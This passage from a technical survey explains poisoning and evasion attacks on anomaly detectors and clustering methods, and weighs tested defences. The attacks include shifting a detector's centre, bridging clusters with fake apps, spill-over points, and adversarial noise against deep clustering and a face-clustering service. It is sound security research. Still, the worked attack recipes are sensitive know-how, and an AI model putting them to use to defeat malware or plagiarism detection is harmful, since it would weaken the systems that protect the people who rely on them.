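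Kloft and Laskov conclude that an attack on a target beyond the cap fails even with infinite effort. This is slightly too strong, because the cap applies to the average displacement and a lucky attacker could exceed it. Their bound on the variance allows a standard deviation of up to about 0.024 for n = 1,000 and ν = 0.05, which is nearly half the cap. With n = 100,000, that limit falls to about 0.0024. Their simulation used this larger window, and the measured displacement stayed very close to the predicted curve.

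The derivation also assumes that the detector accepts every normal point, even after the ball has moved. In reality, as the ball moves, it leaves out some normal points on the side opposite the attack, and the detector rejects them. Those points no longer pull the centre back, so the attacker's share of the accepted points rises and the ball moves faster. If the ball no longer contains any normal data, the attacker has full control.

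These rejections are false alarms, which suggests a defence. The operator sets a maximum false alarm rate α, and if the detector exceeds it, they restore an earlier, safe version. Kloft and Laskov prove that the cap then becomes:

E(D) ≤ (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

For ν = 0.05, this is 0.058 with α = 0.005 and 0.063 with α = 0.01, both slightly higher than the original cap of 0.053. Once the detector can reject normal points, the false alarm limit therefore keeps the cap close to its original value but does not tighten it. The proof also assumes that normal data are symmetric about the original centre along the line to the target.

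### A check on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on web requests recorded over ten days at Fraunhofer FIRST, a German research institute. They used 2,950 normal requests and 69 attacks based on 20 exploits from Metasploit, a toolkit for penetration testing. They represented each request as a list of counts, one for every possible sequence of three bytes, scaled so that a request's length did not affect its score. This gave almost 17 million dimensions, but about 250 combinations of them captured 99% of the variation.

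In the first experiment, the attacker controlled all new data and the detector used nearest-out with a window of 250 requests. The attacker had to overwrite at most 35% of the window, or about 88 requests, before the detector accepted the exploit. The centre moved steadily, as the theory predicts, but at about half the average-out rate. Kloft and Laskov attribute the shortfall to the approximations needed to build the attack.

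Those approximations are needed because most lists of counts do not correspond to any string of bytes, and finding the closest string is computationally hard. Kloft and Laskov propose joining pieces of real requests in the right proportions. The result can go in the body of a GET request (the ordinary request for a web page), where a server should ignore it. Such requests can become very long, which might expose the attacker.

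The second experiment measured how far each exploit lay from the edge of a ball fitted to 1,000 normal requests. The distances ranged from 0.058 to 0.179 radii, so an attacker would need to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. These exploits are far closer to normal than the target in the D = 3 example. To move the centre by 0.179 radii, an attacker with full control needs 179 points under average-out and about 196 if the detector keeps every point. Long memory would hardly have helped here, because it gives exponential protection only against distant targets.

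Kloft and Laskov then simulated the whole attack for one of the furthest exploits, which targets a flaw in Microsoft's web server. The formula predicts that the attacker needs 15.2% of the traffic. The attack succeeded with 16% and failed with 14%. With a false alarm limit of 0.005, the corrected formula guarantees safety only up to about 14.8%. Both figures closely match the simulation, but it covered only one exploit and one set of recorded traffic.

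How hard it is for an attacker to supply 15% of the traffic depends on the site. The attacker would have to send about 1.8 million requests a day to a server that receives 10 million normal ones, but only 36 a day to an internal server that receives 200.

### What the proofs leave out

Some of the assumptions favour the attacker, which makes the guarantees safer. Real attackers rarely know the exact centre at every moment and can't always build the ideal attack point. Other assumptions favour the defender.

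These bounds assume that the detector's radius stays fixed. Kloft and Laskov justify this by noting that operators usually set the threshold by hand after looking at alarms, and they warn that a learned radius could be poisoned. None of the bounds would apply to a detector that sets its threshold at the highest training score, as in the earlier example. The proofs also assume that the detector starts with clean data, which operators rarely have.

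The cap assumes that normal traffic keeps the same mean, but operators retrain because traffic changes. If ordinary traffic drifts towards the attacker's target, the centre will move in that direction without any poisoning, and an attacker who can wait may only need to move it the small distance that remains.

The model assumes that attack points arrive at random among the normal ones, but a real attacker can send them all together at a quiet hour. With a window of 1,000 under average-out, 179 attack requests in a row move the centre by 0.179 radii, even if they make up a tiny share of the day's traffic. An operator who relies on the cap must therefore limit the attacker's share over every stretch of traffic about as long as the window, not just over each day.

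The false alarm limit requires someone to know which alarms are false. Kloft and Laskov measured the rate on 500 requests that they knew to be normal, so a limit of 0.005 amounts to two and a half requests. For a live system, they suggest storing incoming traffic, for example for 24 hours, and estimating the rate before the detector learns from it. If the stored traffic includes the attacker's points, the estimate will be too low because the detector accepts all of them. A fixed set of verified requests avoids this but goes out of date.

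An operator also needs to know which attack to expect, because the share of poison samples required depends on the distance to a particular target. To address this, Bhargava tries to estimate the minimum number of poison samples that an unknown attack would need. The formulas apply only to detectors that use distance from a mean. They extend to kernels if the assumptions about normal data still hold, but not to autoencoders or PCA. Nelson (2010) tested slow poisoning of PCA experimentally in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*.

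### Weaker guarantees for clustering

The bounds above depend on the detector rejecting distant points. K-means, by contrast, assigns every point to a cluster, however distant, and includes it in that cluster's mean.

Statisticians describe this weakness with the breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that an adversary must control to push an estimate arbitrarily far. For both the mean and k-means, it is one point in n. For example, if k = 2 and an attacker adds one file larger than about 21.3 to the files at 1, 2, 3, 9, 10 and 11, the best solution gives the new file its own cluster and merges the other six. The attacker can then move the centre of the new file's cluster as far as they like. With 1,000 files in each group instead of three, one file would still be enough, but it would have to be larger than about 189.

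Restricting the range of allowed values limits how far the centre can move but does not protect the grouping. If the analyst rejects any file larger than 20, adding one file of size 20 leaves the two trios separate, but adding two merges them.

*Bilevel Models for Adversarial Learning and A Case Study* proves a guarantee for convex clustering, which gives each point xᵢ a representative yᵢ and minimises:

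½ Σ ‖yᵢ − xᵢ‖² + γ Σ wᵢⱼ ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖

The first sum keeps representatives near their points, and the second, taken over all pairs, pulls representatives together. Points whose representatives coincide form a cluster. The parameter γ sets the strength of the pull, and wᵢⱼ is the weight for each pair. The theorem gives a range for γ, calculated from the altered data. If γ lies in that range, and the weights within each cluster are positive and sufficiently even, the altered data produce the same clusters as the original data.

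With equal weights of 1, γ must be at least the width of each cluster divided by its number of points, or the cluster will split. It must also be less than the distance between any two cluster means divided by 2n − n₁ − n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of those two clusters, or they may merge. For the values 0, 2, 10 and 14, the clusters are {0, 2} and {10, 14}, and γ must be at least 2 and less than 2.75. If an attacker changes the 10 to 17, the range becomes 1.5 to 3.625. If the analyst chose γ = 2.5, the clusters stay the same because 2.5 is still in the range.

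According to the paper, the third value can lie anywhere between 8.8 and about 22.7 without changing the result. This holds only if the analyst can choose a new γ for each change, because the calculation checks only that some suitable γ exists. With γ fixed at 2.5, the safe range is 9 to 19. If the third value is 22, γ must be at least 4 to keep the result, so with γ at 2.5 the algorithm puts 14 and 22 in separate clusters.

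The theorem covers only the case in which nothing changes. It doesn't limit the damage once the data leave the safe range, so it gives clustering no counterpart to the cap of ν/(1 − ν). Measuring the damage is part of the difficulty. The paper studies the square of the distance Biggio and colleagues use to compare groupings, and shows that moving s of n points from one cluster to the other in a two-cluster grouping gives a squared distance of 2s(n − s). In earlier work on making points spill over between two clusters, researchers expected this value to rise with every point moved, but it falls once s passes half of n.

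For example, take a cluster of four files and a cluster of one. Moving two files from the larger cluster to the smaller gives a distance of 12, and so does moving three. Because cluster names are arbitrary, moving three files produces the same grouping as swapping just two, the lone file and one of the four. The paper still treats the equal distances as a flaw in the measure.

Damage from poisoning can start abruptly. An experiment on 100 flowers from the Iris dataset, using one measurement per flower, added the same amount to the measurements of five flowers. The clusters did not change for any amount between −1.15 and 4.30, but at 4.30 six flowers changed cluster at once. Larger shifts did not always do more harm. The damage peaked at 4,974 for a shift of −6.45, and a shift of −8 moved fewer flowers. Trying shifts one by one found this peak, but a general-purpose optimiser stopped at 4,470.

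## Experiments on conventional clustering algorithms

Adding a single point can ruin one clustering algorithm's output and leave another's intact. For example, single linkage with a cut at 3 puts files of sizes 0, 1, 2, 6, 7 and 8 into two groups, because the gap between 2 and 6 is 4. If an attacker adds a file of size 4, no gap is wider than 2, and all seven files become one group. K-means with k = 2 also starts with these two groups, but it adds the new file to one of them and leaves the other six files where they were. If the attacker instead adds a file of size 100, single linkage leaves it on its own and groups the rest as before, while k-means gives it its own cluster and merges the other six.

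Researchers have tested attacks built for one particular algorithm and attacks that find damaging points by trial and error.

### Fringes and bridges

Dutrisac and Skillicorn (2008), in *Hiding clusters in adversarial settings*, considered people who want to hide from an analyst. Their records are unusual because their activities are illicit, but only slightly unusual because they try to look normal. Such records form small clusters on the fringes of normal ones. In the example, two files at 10 and 10.5 form a small group, but single linkage with a cut at 3 puts them in the same cluster as {6, 7, 8}. According to Dutrisac and Skillicorn, many mainstream algorithms cannot detect fringe clusters, and a few carefully chosen extra records also defeat more sophisticated algorithms. Biggio and colleagues credit Dutrisac and Skillicorn with both fringe placement and bridging. The work grew out of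 research on surveillance, and Dutrisac's 2007 master's thesis, *Counter-Surveillance in an Algorithmic World*, had already described attacks on cluster analysis and two other data-mining methods.

### Searching for the best bridge

An attacker can find the weak points of a single-linkage clustering from its dendrogram. A cut that leaves k clusters severs k − 1 links, each of which connects two points in different clusters. Biggio and colleagues consider only one candidate point per severed link, placed between its two ends. They add the best candidate, cluster the data again and repeat.

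They tried three ways of picking the best candidate. "Bridge (Best)" reruns the clustering with each candidate and keeps the one that changes the grouping most. "Bridge (Hard)" saves time by assuming that a candidate will merge the two clusters it touches. "Bridge (Soft)" replaces yes-or-no cluster membership with probabilities, so a candidate gets a partial score for starting a long bridge that will need several points. For comparison, they tried adding a random point at each step, and adding the best of k − 1 random points.

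The three datasets were an artificial one with two banana-shaped clouds of points, a malware collection from March 2010, and images of the handwritten digits 0, 1 and 6. The malware features described each sample's web traffic, such as the number of requests and the average length of the addresses. Each experiment ran five times. The table shows the average number of final clusters that an original cluster's points ended up in, where 1 means the cluster stayed whole.

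| Data | Original points | Clusters before | Points added | Best of several random points | Bridge (Soft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bananas | 80 | 4 | 20 | 1.40 | 3.85 |
| Malware | 475 | About 9 | 25 | 1.00 | 2.76 |
| Digits | 990 | 3 | 10 | 1.00 | 33.9 |

(The paper's formula takes the most fragmented cluster instead of the average. But that would give a whole number in each run, and no five whole numbers average 3.85.)

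The attacker controlled only 1% of the data in the digits experiment, but the size of the effect mostly reflects a limit of 100 final clusters. Three digits spread over 100 clusters come to about 33 each. The speed of the collapse is more informative, because the number of clusters reached the limit when the attacker had added only about two images. Almost every final cluster still contained only one digit, so the analyst would have seen many small, pure groups.

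The bridge-building method breaks clusters up because the cut is chosen to stay as close as possible to the original grouping. Once a bridge has narrowed the gap between two clusters, only a lower cut keeps them apart, and that cut also breaks up loosely packed clusters. If the operator used a fixed cut, the bridged clusters would merge instead.

Random points did some damage to the banana-shaped clusters but none to the malware or the digits, where each random point just became a new cluster. Each digit image has 784 pixels, so it is a point in 784 dimensions, where a random point almost never falls between two clusters. Biggio and colleagues warn against treating this as protection, because the same clusters were the most fragile against well-placed points. The first attack images looked like the pairs of digits they were meant to connect.

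On the malware data, Bridge (Soft) did best because some clusters were too far apart for a single point to connect them. Bridge (Soft) and Bridge (Hard) left about 20 to 25 clusters instead of nine. An analyst who writes one signature per malware family would then write more signatures, each based on fewer samples.

The digits were easy to cluster because Biggio and colleagues had kept only the images closest to each digit's average. They also did not test any defences.

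### Hiding threes among sixes

To test obfuscation, Biggio and colleagues added 100 images of the digit 3 to images of the same three digits. The attacker wanted the 3s to join the cluster of 6s without changing the other clusters. The attack moved each 3 in a straight line towards the nearest 6, by at most a distance d_max, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

With a small d_max, the cluster of 3s broke into two or three pieces. With d_max between about 3 and 4, the attack worked almost perfectly. The algorithm returned three clusters, with the 3s and 6s together, and the altered images still looked like 3s to a person. With d_max above 4, the attack became less effective again, as some of the 3s split off from the 6s.

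Biggio and colleagues explain that at moderate distances some of the altered 3s act as bridges for the rest, and when those images move further towards the 6s, they leave a gap behind them. A cleverer attacker might alter only a few images, leave them halfway and let the untouched 3s follow. Biggio and colleagues suggested this but did not try it. (Some of them later attacked Malheur, a complete malware-clustering tool.)

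### Merging clusters of apps

DBSCAN also joins points through chains of neighbours, so bridging works against it. Crussell and Kegelmeyer (2015), in *Attacking DBSCAN for Fun and Profit*, attacked AnDarwin, a tool that Crussell had helped to build. AnDarwin looks for plagiarised Android apps and had processed 265,000 apps from 17 markets. It clusters apps with similar code and reports copying if a cluster contains apps by more than one author.

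In Crussell and Kegelmeyer's "confidence attack", the attacker merges unrelated clusters until the operator stops trusting the tool or wastes time on false alarms. To merge two clusters, the attacker builds a chain of fake apps ("data mines") between them, then moves on to the next pair.

AnDarwin treats an app as a set of features, each recording whether the app contains a certain kind of code. The similarity of two apps is the number of features they share divided by the number that at least one of them has. Two apps are neighbours if their similarity is at least a threshold T. Suppose T is 0.5, and apps A and B have 30 features each and none in common. The attacker makes one app with 20 features from A and 10 from B, and another with 10 of those 20 A features, the same 10 B features and 10 more from B. In the chain from A through the two new apps to B, each app shares 20 features with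 the next, out of 40 in total, so the similarity is exactly 0.5 and DBSCAN joins A to B.

In general, if A and B are the same size, the number of fake apps needed is:

(1 + T)/(1 − T) − 1

This gives 2 for T = 0.5, 8 for T = 0.8 and 18 for T = 0.9. The formula holds when DBSCAN requires at most three points in a neighbourhood, counting the point itself. Crussell and Kegelmeyer, in *Attacking DBSCAN for Fun and Profit, Supplementary Material*, extend it to a larger minimum, MinPts, by replacing T with T^(2/(MinPts − 1)). The fake apps must then be closer together so that each has enough neighbours. With T = 0.8 and MinPts = 5, the attacker needs 17 instead of 8, plus at most ten more to make the ends of the chain dense enough.

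If B is much larger than A, the attacker first builds a series of increasingly large apps, each up to 1/T times the size of the last. With T = 0.5, four of these are enough to go from 30 features to 300.

The defender can raise T or MinPts to make the attack harder, but AnDarwin would then miss some real plagiarism. The attacker's work also grows slowly. Raising T from 0.8 to 0.9 limits AnDarwin to much closer copies, but the attacker needs only ten more apps per merger.

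Crussell and Kegelmeyer tested the attack on 273 randomly chosen clusters containing 1,394 apps, and tried merging them in eight different orders. They report that even a small number of mergers greatly reduced the accuracy of plagiarism detection. This makes sense given AnDarwin's rule, because merging two honest clusters by different authors creates a false accusation against everyone in them.

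In this experiment, the adjusted Rand index fell much faster than adjusted mutual information (AMI) and homogeneity. AMI resembles NMI but corrects for chance, so 1 means identical groupings and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Homogeneity measures how close each cluster comes to containing only one true group. A tester who tracked only AMI and homogeneity might have thought the early mergers harmless.

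The attack operated on AnDarwin's representation of the apps. Crussell and Kegelmeyer argue that it is feasible in practice because AnDarwin analyses an app's code without running it. An attacker could presumably add code that never runs, copied from another app.

### Moving one point to regroup others

Chhabra, Roy and Mohapatra (2019), in *Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms*, changed one existing point so that other, unaltered points switched clusters. They call the points that switched spill-over samples.

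A small k-means example shows how this can happen. Suppose there are two files at 0, one at 17, one at 20 and twelve at 33. With k = 2, the first four form a cluster centred at 9.25, and the boundary with the other cluster is at 21.1. The attacker changes the file at 17 to 33. The three files left in the first cluster are centred at 6.7, so the boundary moves to 19.8 and the file at 20 switches clusters.

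The proof for k-means generalises this. Let c₁ and c₂ be the two centres and n₁ the size of the first cluster. The attacker moves a point x from the first cluster to c₂, where it can hardly look like an outlier. Assume that no other point switches. Then c₂ stays put, and the first centre moves from c₁ to c₁′, where:

c₁ − c₁′ = (x − c₁)/(n₁ − 1)

Now take another point y in the first cluster, on the same side of c₁ as x. Let α be the amount by which its squared distance to c₂ exceeds its squared distance to c₁. The loss of x raises y's squared distance to its own centre by:

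‖c₁ − c₁′‖² + 2(y − c₁)·(c₁ − c₁′)

If the increase is more than α, y is now closer to c₂ and must switch clusters, which contradicts the assumption. In the example, α is 53.4 for the file at 20 and the increase is 62.2.

The theorem guarantees a spill-over only if some y lies close enough to the boundary. In a large cluster, few points will be close enough, because the centre moves so little. With 200 points, it moves by only 1/199 of its distance from x.

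Chhabra and colleagues' actual attack doesn't need the formula. It picks the point in one cluster nearest the other cluster's centre, then tries changes to it. After each change, it reruns the clustering and measures how much the grouping has changed. A gradient-free optimiser chooses the next change to try. The nearest point isn't always the best choice. In the example, it would be the file at 20, and moving that file to 33 would leave the file at 17 in its original cluster.

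The experiments used k-means and Ward's method, a form of hierarchical clustering that at each step merges the two groups whose union adds least to the sum of squared distances. The k-means counts below include the altered point.

| Algorithm | Attack | Size of the first cluster | Points that switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward | Small digit images, 4s to 1s | 181 | 24 |
| Ward | Small digit images, 9s to 8s | 164 | 21 |
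| Ward | Larger digit images, 4s to 1s | 192 | 11 |
| Ward | Larger digit images, 3s to 2s | 176 | 2 |
| K-means | Wheat seeds | 79 | 2 |
| K-means | Hand postures | 209 | 5 |

The effects on k-means were as small as the proof suggests. Ward's method did worse, possibly because it merges whole groups, so one changed merger can move a whole branch of the tree. Chhabra and colleagues have no theory for Ward's method.

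They call the attack black-box because the attacker does not know the algorithm, but the attacker needs the full dataset, the ability to rerun the clustering, and at least an approximate version of the algorithm's distance measure. A second theorem is meant to show that an approximate measure is good enough, but it proves only that a spill-over under the approximate measure may also occur under the true one.

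### Attacks that only query the algorithm

*A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering* (Cinà, Torcinovich and Pelillo, 2020) lets the attacker change many points at once. The attacker again has the data and can submit altered versions to see how the algorithm groups the points, but knows nothing else about the algorithm.

The search is a genetic algorithm, which improves candidate solutions by mixing and mutating them. A candidate here is a table of changes, with an entry for each feature of each point the attacker controls. In every round, the attacker:

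1. picks an earlier candidate, favouring those with good scores;
2. swaps some of its entries into the latest candidate;
3. changes some entries at random and resets a few to zero;
4. submits the altered data and scores the result.

The score rewards a low AMI between the groupings before and after the attack, and penalises large changes and changes to many entries. To speed up the search, Cinà and colleagues allow changes only towards the target cluster's centre. Each round uses one query, and the main experiments used 110.

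They prove that the search finds the best possible attack if it runs forever. This guarantee is weak because the random changes can produce any allowed candidate, and blind guessing would also find it eventually. The guarantee doesn't cover a search limited to 110 queries.

The main experiments used pictures of clothes, photographs and newspaper articles. The targets included Ward's method, spectral clustering (which groups points using a graph of their similarities) and k-means++, a version of k-means that spreads out its starting centres. The groupings got steadily worse as the attacker changed more points by larger amounts. K-means++ held up better than spectral clustering. For the photographs, Cinà and colleagues clustered features from a neural network instead of raw pixels, which improved the results on unaltered data but did not stop the attack.

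These experiments often gave the attacker a generous budget. In the clothing data, the attacker altered up to 60% of one cluster and chose the points nearest the target cluster. Someone who uploads a few files to a malware collection can't pick out and alter other people's files.

Cinà and colleagues compared the genetic search directly with Chhabra and colleagues' spill-over attack, letting each alter only one image. In a test where Ward's method separated 3s from 2s and the cluster of 3s was the target, the spill-over attack changed 413 pixels and made two images switch clusters. With the same limit on the change to any pixel, the genetic search changed about 30 pixels and made 12 images switch. On the other datasets the two attacks moved similar numbers of points, but the genetic search usually altered fewer features. Cinà and colleagues also noticed that some spill-over images had pixel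 values outside the permitted range. Clipping them to that range cut the number of switched images from 24 to 21 in one test and from 11 to 9 in another. A range check would have caught these images, although Chhabra and colleagues had checked that their altered points were not outliers.

Cinà and colleagues also tested an attacker with no access to the target data. They built the attack on one random sample of 1,600 clothing images and evaluated it on another, and the attack still damaged the clustering.

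They attacked k-means++ on 2,000 images of ankle boots and shirts, then also gave the altered images to two support vector machines, two random forests and a neural network, all trained on 60,000 clean images. All five became less accurate as the changes grew. For the classifiers this was evasion, because their training data were clean. The result is not very surprising, since the attack pushes boots towards the average shirt, which should eventually fool a classifier that has learned to tell the two apart.

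### Faster attacks on density-based clustering

Each query in such a search requires clustering the whole dataset again, which is slow for density-based methods. *Sonic* (Villani, Lazzaro and colleagues, January 2026) presents a way around this for HDBSCAN*, a descendant of DBSCAN that automatically sets suitable radii for different parts of the data.

Sonic's surrogate is FISHDBC, an approximate version of HDBSCAN* that can add new points without starting over. Sonic clusters the unaltered data once, saves the result, and adds only the altered points in each round. It is otherwise a genetic search much like the earlier one, but the attacker now knows which algorithm to imitate.

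With 1% of the data altered, Sonic was 27 times faster on 4,000 digit images than the same kind of search run directly on HDBSCAN*, and 84 times faster on photographs. The advantage shrinks as the attacker alters more points. At 10%, Sonic was 8 to 10 times faster on the digits and 22 times faster on the photographs. On datasets with fewer than about 500 points or 200 features, it was no faster. Sonic did about as much damage as the direct search.

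Villani and colleagues then ran the poisoned data through algorithms the attack was not designed for. The table shows the AMI between the clean and poisoned clusterings on two datasets, so lower numbers mean more damage. DBSCAN* is DBSCAN without border points.

| Algorithm | First dataset, 1% altered | First dataset, 10% altered | Second dataset, 5% altered | Second dataset, 10% altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
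| HDBSCAN* | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| DBSCAN* | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Single linkage | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Complete linkage | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Average linkage | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Ward | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

In the 10% columns, the attacker could also change each feature by a larger amount. DBSCAN* and single linkage, which follow chains of close neighbours, collapsed even under the smallest attack. The other linkage methods did much better, and the opening example suggests why. Complete linkage measures the distance between two groups by their furthest members. It joins {0, 1, 2} to {6, 7, 8} only at distance 8, and adding a file at 4 doesn't change that.

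A clustering method that resists a borrowed attack can still be vulnerable to a direct one. When Villani and colleagues ran the slow search directly against Ward's method on the second dataset, altering 10% of the data, the AMI fell to about 0.58, compared with 0.93 under the borrowed attack. But a direct attack that altered 1% of the first dataset left the AMI at about 0.98. Choosing a linkage that is not sensitive to bridges therefore seems to make attacks harder, at least on these data.

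### Comparing knowledge, budget and damage

| Attack | What the attacker has | What the attacker changes | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridging single linkage | Data, features, algorithm and settings | Adds 1% to 20% | Original clusters split into 2.8 pieces (malware) or about 34 (digits) on average |
| Obfuscation of digits | The same | Alters all 100 of the attacker's images | The 3s join the 6s |
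| Data mines in DBSCAN | Data and threshold | Adds 8 apps per merger at T = 0.8 | Any two chosen clusters merge |
| Spill-over | Data, approximate distances, reruns | Alters one point | 2 to 24 points switch |
| Query-only genetic search | Data and about 110 queries | Alters one point, or up to 60% of a cluster | 2 to 24 points switch with one altered point |
| Sonic | Data and algorithm | Alters 1% | AMI of 0.15 for HDBSCAN* on one dataset |

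These results show that even the weakest attackers in this literature are well informed. The "black-box" attackers can rerun the clustering many times, and they have the victim's data in every test except the one with a second sample of clothes. An outsider who sends files to a honeypot would first have to build a surrogate dataset and would get no feedback from the real system. The results cannot be used to rank the attacks, because the datasets and the measures of damage differ.

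A bridge built on a surrogate dataset may miss the real gap and form a useless cluster of its own, as the random points did in the malware experiment. Against DBSCAN, the attacker can reduce this risk by starting the chain from apps they have seen in the collection.

### Defences that researchers have tested

One plausible defence is to run several clusterings and keep the best. Cinà and colleagues tested this on newspaper articles about baseball and guns. They ran k-means 20 times from random starts and spectral clustering with three measures of similarity, and for each method kept the result with the best-separated clusters. The attack still degraded both, although the defence seemed to help spectral clustering when the changes were small. Keeping only one result does nothing about the poisoned points, which every run has to group, so a method that combines the groupings might behave differently.

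Crussell and Kegelmeyer tried to find the fake apps and delete them. The defender simulates the attack on their own data to produce fake apps with known labels, then trains a supervised classifier to recognise fake apps by measures of how much each app looks like an outlier. The defender removes the apps it flags and runs DBSCAN again.

The defender has to guess how many mergers to simulate. Guessing too low worked well, and training on as few as five mergers restored plagiarism detection almost completely. The clean-up was less stable after many mergers when the attacker started with the clusters that contained the most original apps, an order that also did damage quickly. In all these tests the defender simulated the attacker's order of mergers. Crussell and Kegelmeyer point out that a real defender is unlikely to know this order, and they leave tests without that knowledge to later work.

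## Experiments on clustering by neural networks

Conventional clustering works badly on raw photographs. Shifting a photo of a dog on a lawn a few pixels to the left changes almost every pixel value, so k-means may place the shifted copy further from the original than a photo of a cat on the same lawn. Deep clustering avoids this by training a neural network to turn each image into a shorter list of numbers, called a representation, so that images of similar things have similar representations.

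### How a network learns to group images

Contrastive Clustering (CC) is a typical model and a frequent target in the experiments below. During training, it makes two altered copies of each image, called views, by randomly cropping, resizing, flipping and recolouring it. An encoder turns every view into a representation, and training minimises this loss for each one:

ℓ = −log( e^(s/τ) / (e^(s/τ) + Σ e^(sⱼ/τ)) )

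Here s is the similarity between the two views of the same image, each sⱼ is the similarity to a view of another image in the same batch, and τ is a constant that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. Suppose a view has a similarity of 0.8 to the other view of its image and 0.2 to both views of one other image. With τ = 0.5, the loss is 0.47. If training raises the 0.8 to 1 and lowers the 0.2 to 0, the loss falls to 0.24. The network therefore learns to rely on features that the alterations preserve and that distinguish one image from another.

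A clustering head then turns each representation into k probabilities, one per cluster. A second loss is lower when each cluster receives the same images in both views. An extra term spreads the images across clusters, because the network could otherwise put every image into one cluster.

After training, the operator freezes the network. The network then passes each new image through the encoder and the head and assigns it to the cluster with the highest probability. Unlike single linkage, such a model has a test phase, so an attacker can use evasion or plant a backdoor to trigger later.

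### Noise that moves an image to another cluster

Chhabra, Sekhari and Mohapatra (2022), in *On the Robustness of Deep Clustering Models*, tested evasion on six deep clustering models. Their attacker has the training data but doesn't know which model the operator uses. The attacker can submit images and see the cluster probabilities, and looks for noise δ that changes those probabilities as much as possible:

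maximise ‖M − C(x + δ)‖ subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

M is the list of probabilities for the original image x, C(x + δ) is the list for the altered image, and ε limits the size of the noise. If the model gives an image the probabilities 0.9, 0.1 and 0, moving it entirely to the second cluster changes the list by 1.27, and moving it entirely to the third changes it by 1.35. The objective therefore favours moving the image to the cluster with the lowest original probability.

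Chhabra and colleagues train a generator, a network that takes an image and outputs noise for it, so that they don't have to solve the problem separately for every image. A second network, the discriminator, is trained to tell altered images from originals. Training penalizes the generator when the discriminator succeeds or when the noise exceeds ε. Once trained, the generator can alter new images of the same kind without further queries.

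Generators like this normally learn from gradients passed back through the target model, but an attacker who sees only the model's output probabilities doesn't have those gradients. Chhabra and colleagues call their method derivative-free, but such an attacker might find the generator harder to train than it was in the experiments.

The table shows accuracy, in percent, on three collections of photographs before and after the attack. Researchers calculate accuracy by matching clusters to true classes in the way that assigns the most images correctly.

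| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 79 → 10 | 43 → 7 | 85 → 12 |
| MiCE | 83 → 44 | 44 → 20 | 62 → 43 |
| NNM | 84 → 41 | 48 → 15 | 81 → 25 |
| SCAN | 82 → 48 | 51 → 14 | 79 → 22 |
| SPICE | 92 → 36 | 54 → 15 | 94 → 16 |
| RUC | 90 → 33 | 53 → 26 | 87 → 30 |

Readers can't use the table to rank the models by robustness, because the noise limit differed between them. On CIFAR-10, for example, ε was 5.5 for MiCE and 15.4 for NNM.

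Most of the altered images ended up in a few clusters. With SPICE on STL-10, the majority joined the cat cluster. This matters because cluster names are arbitrary, so NMI would not change if all the dogs and all the cats merely swapped clusters. The attacker's objective does not rule out such a swap, so the collapse into a few clusters was observed in the experiments but is not mathematically guaranteed. The collapse could also reveal the attack, since an operator who tracks cluster sizes would notice if one cluster suddenly received most of the new images.

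Chhabra and colleagues describe the number of queries as minimal, but they count a batch of 256 images as one query. Training a generator took between 2,150 and 11,360 batches, or roughly 550,000 to 2.9 million images. Even with 400 batches, or about 100,000 images, the attack cut SPICE's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92% to 40%, though it left RUC's at 65%.

In the same test, Chhabra and colleagues compared their generator with SPSA, an attack on supervised classifiers, which estimates slopes by trying small random changes. SPSA needs true labels, so they gave it the model's own predictions instead. SPSA reduced SPICE's NMI on CIFAR-10 from 0.85 to 0.64, while the generator reduced it to 0.24. The two attacks had different noise limits, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the generator's advantage came from its objective.

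The noise was often specific to the model it was made for. On CIFAR-10, images altered to fool SPICE left CC's NMI unchanged at 0.71, while images altered to fool CC reduced it to almost 0. So the noise made for SPICE had not simply ruined the images. Other pairs of models shared more weaknesses. Images altered to fool SCAN cut MiCE's NMI from about 0.74 to 0.24 and RUC's from 0.83 to 0.45.

### Two defences that failed

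RUC is a defence, an add-on that retrains a clustering model, here SCAN, on deliberately altered images. Attackers generally needed more noise to fool it than for the other models, but could still reduce its accuracy to about a third or less. RUC's developers had trained and tested it against attacks borrowed from supervised learning, whereas Chhabra and colleagues trained their generator against RUC directly.

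They also placed an anomaly detector called SSD in front of the clustering model to filter out altered images. It caught an average of 12% on CIFAR-10, 19% on CIFAR-100 and 12% on STL-10. Detection rates varied widely, from under 1% of the CIFAR-10 images altered to attack RUC to 38% of the CIFAR-100 images altered to attack NNM.

The detector's cutoff was the 95th percentile, which presumably means it would also flag about 5% of clean images. On CIFAR-10 it caught about 5% of the images made against CC, SCAN and SPICE, so for those models it was probably no better than flagging images at random.

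### A commercial face-clustering service

Face++ sells a service that sorts photographs of faces by person. It returns the final groups but no probabilities, so Chhabra and colleagues trained a CC model as a surrogate and used it to build the attack. They uploaded ten photographs of each of the 28 people in the Extended Yale Face B dataset. The service's NMI, averaged over ten random selections of photographs, was about 0.97 on the originals and 0.62 on the altered versions.

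Chhabra and colleagues report that the surrogate clustered the faces poorly even before the attack, with an NMI of only 0.30. A surrogate may therefore not need to cluster well to produce images that fool a much better system. However, this one had trained on the whole dataset from which the test photographs came.

The service placed many of the altered faces in just two people's groups. But if it had placed all of them there, NMI could not have exceeded 0.34, because two groups carry at most one bit of information and identifying one of 28 people takes 4.8 bits. The service must still have separated many of the faces.

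### Clustering with borrowed encoders

The models in these experiments date from before 2023. Many newer methods use a public encoder instead of training one for each collection. One such encoder is CLIP, which learned from a huge set of images and their captions. In *VLM4Cluster*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared 17 clustering methods that use public encoders. They fitted each method on clean images, then tested it on new images in which an existing attack, AnyAttack, had changed each pixel value by at most 8 steps out of 255.

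Some of the methods use words as well as images, for example by matching each picture to likely nouns. After the attack, the best average accuracy over 15 datasets among the image-only methods was 47.3%, and the best average NMI was 56.5 out of 100. Six of the eight language-assisted methods matched or beat the best image-only scores on at least two of three measures. But they started from higher scores on many datasets, and Hu and colleagues found that their relative losses were about as large as those of the image-only methods, with several losing more than 40% of their ARI.

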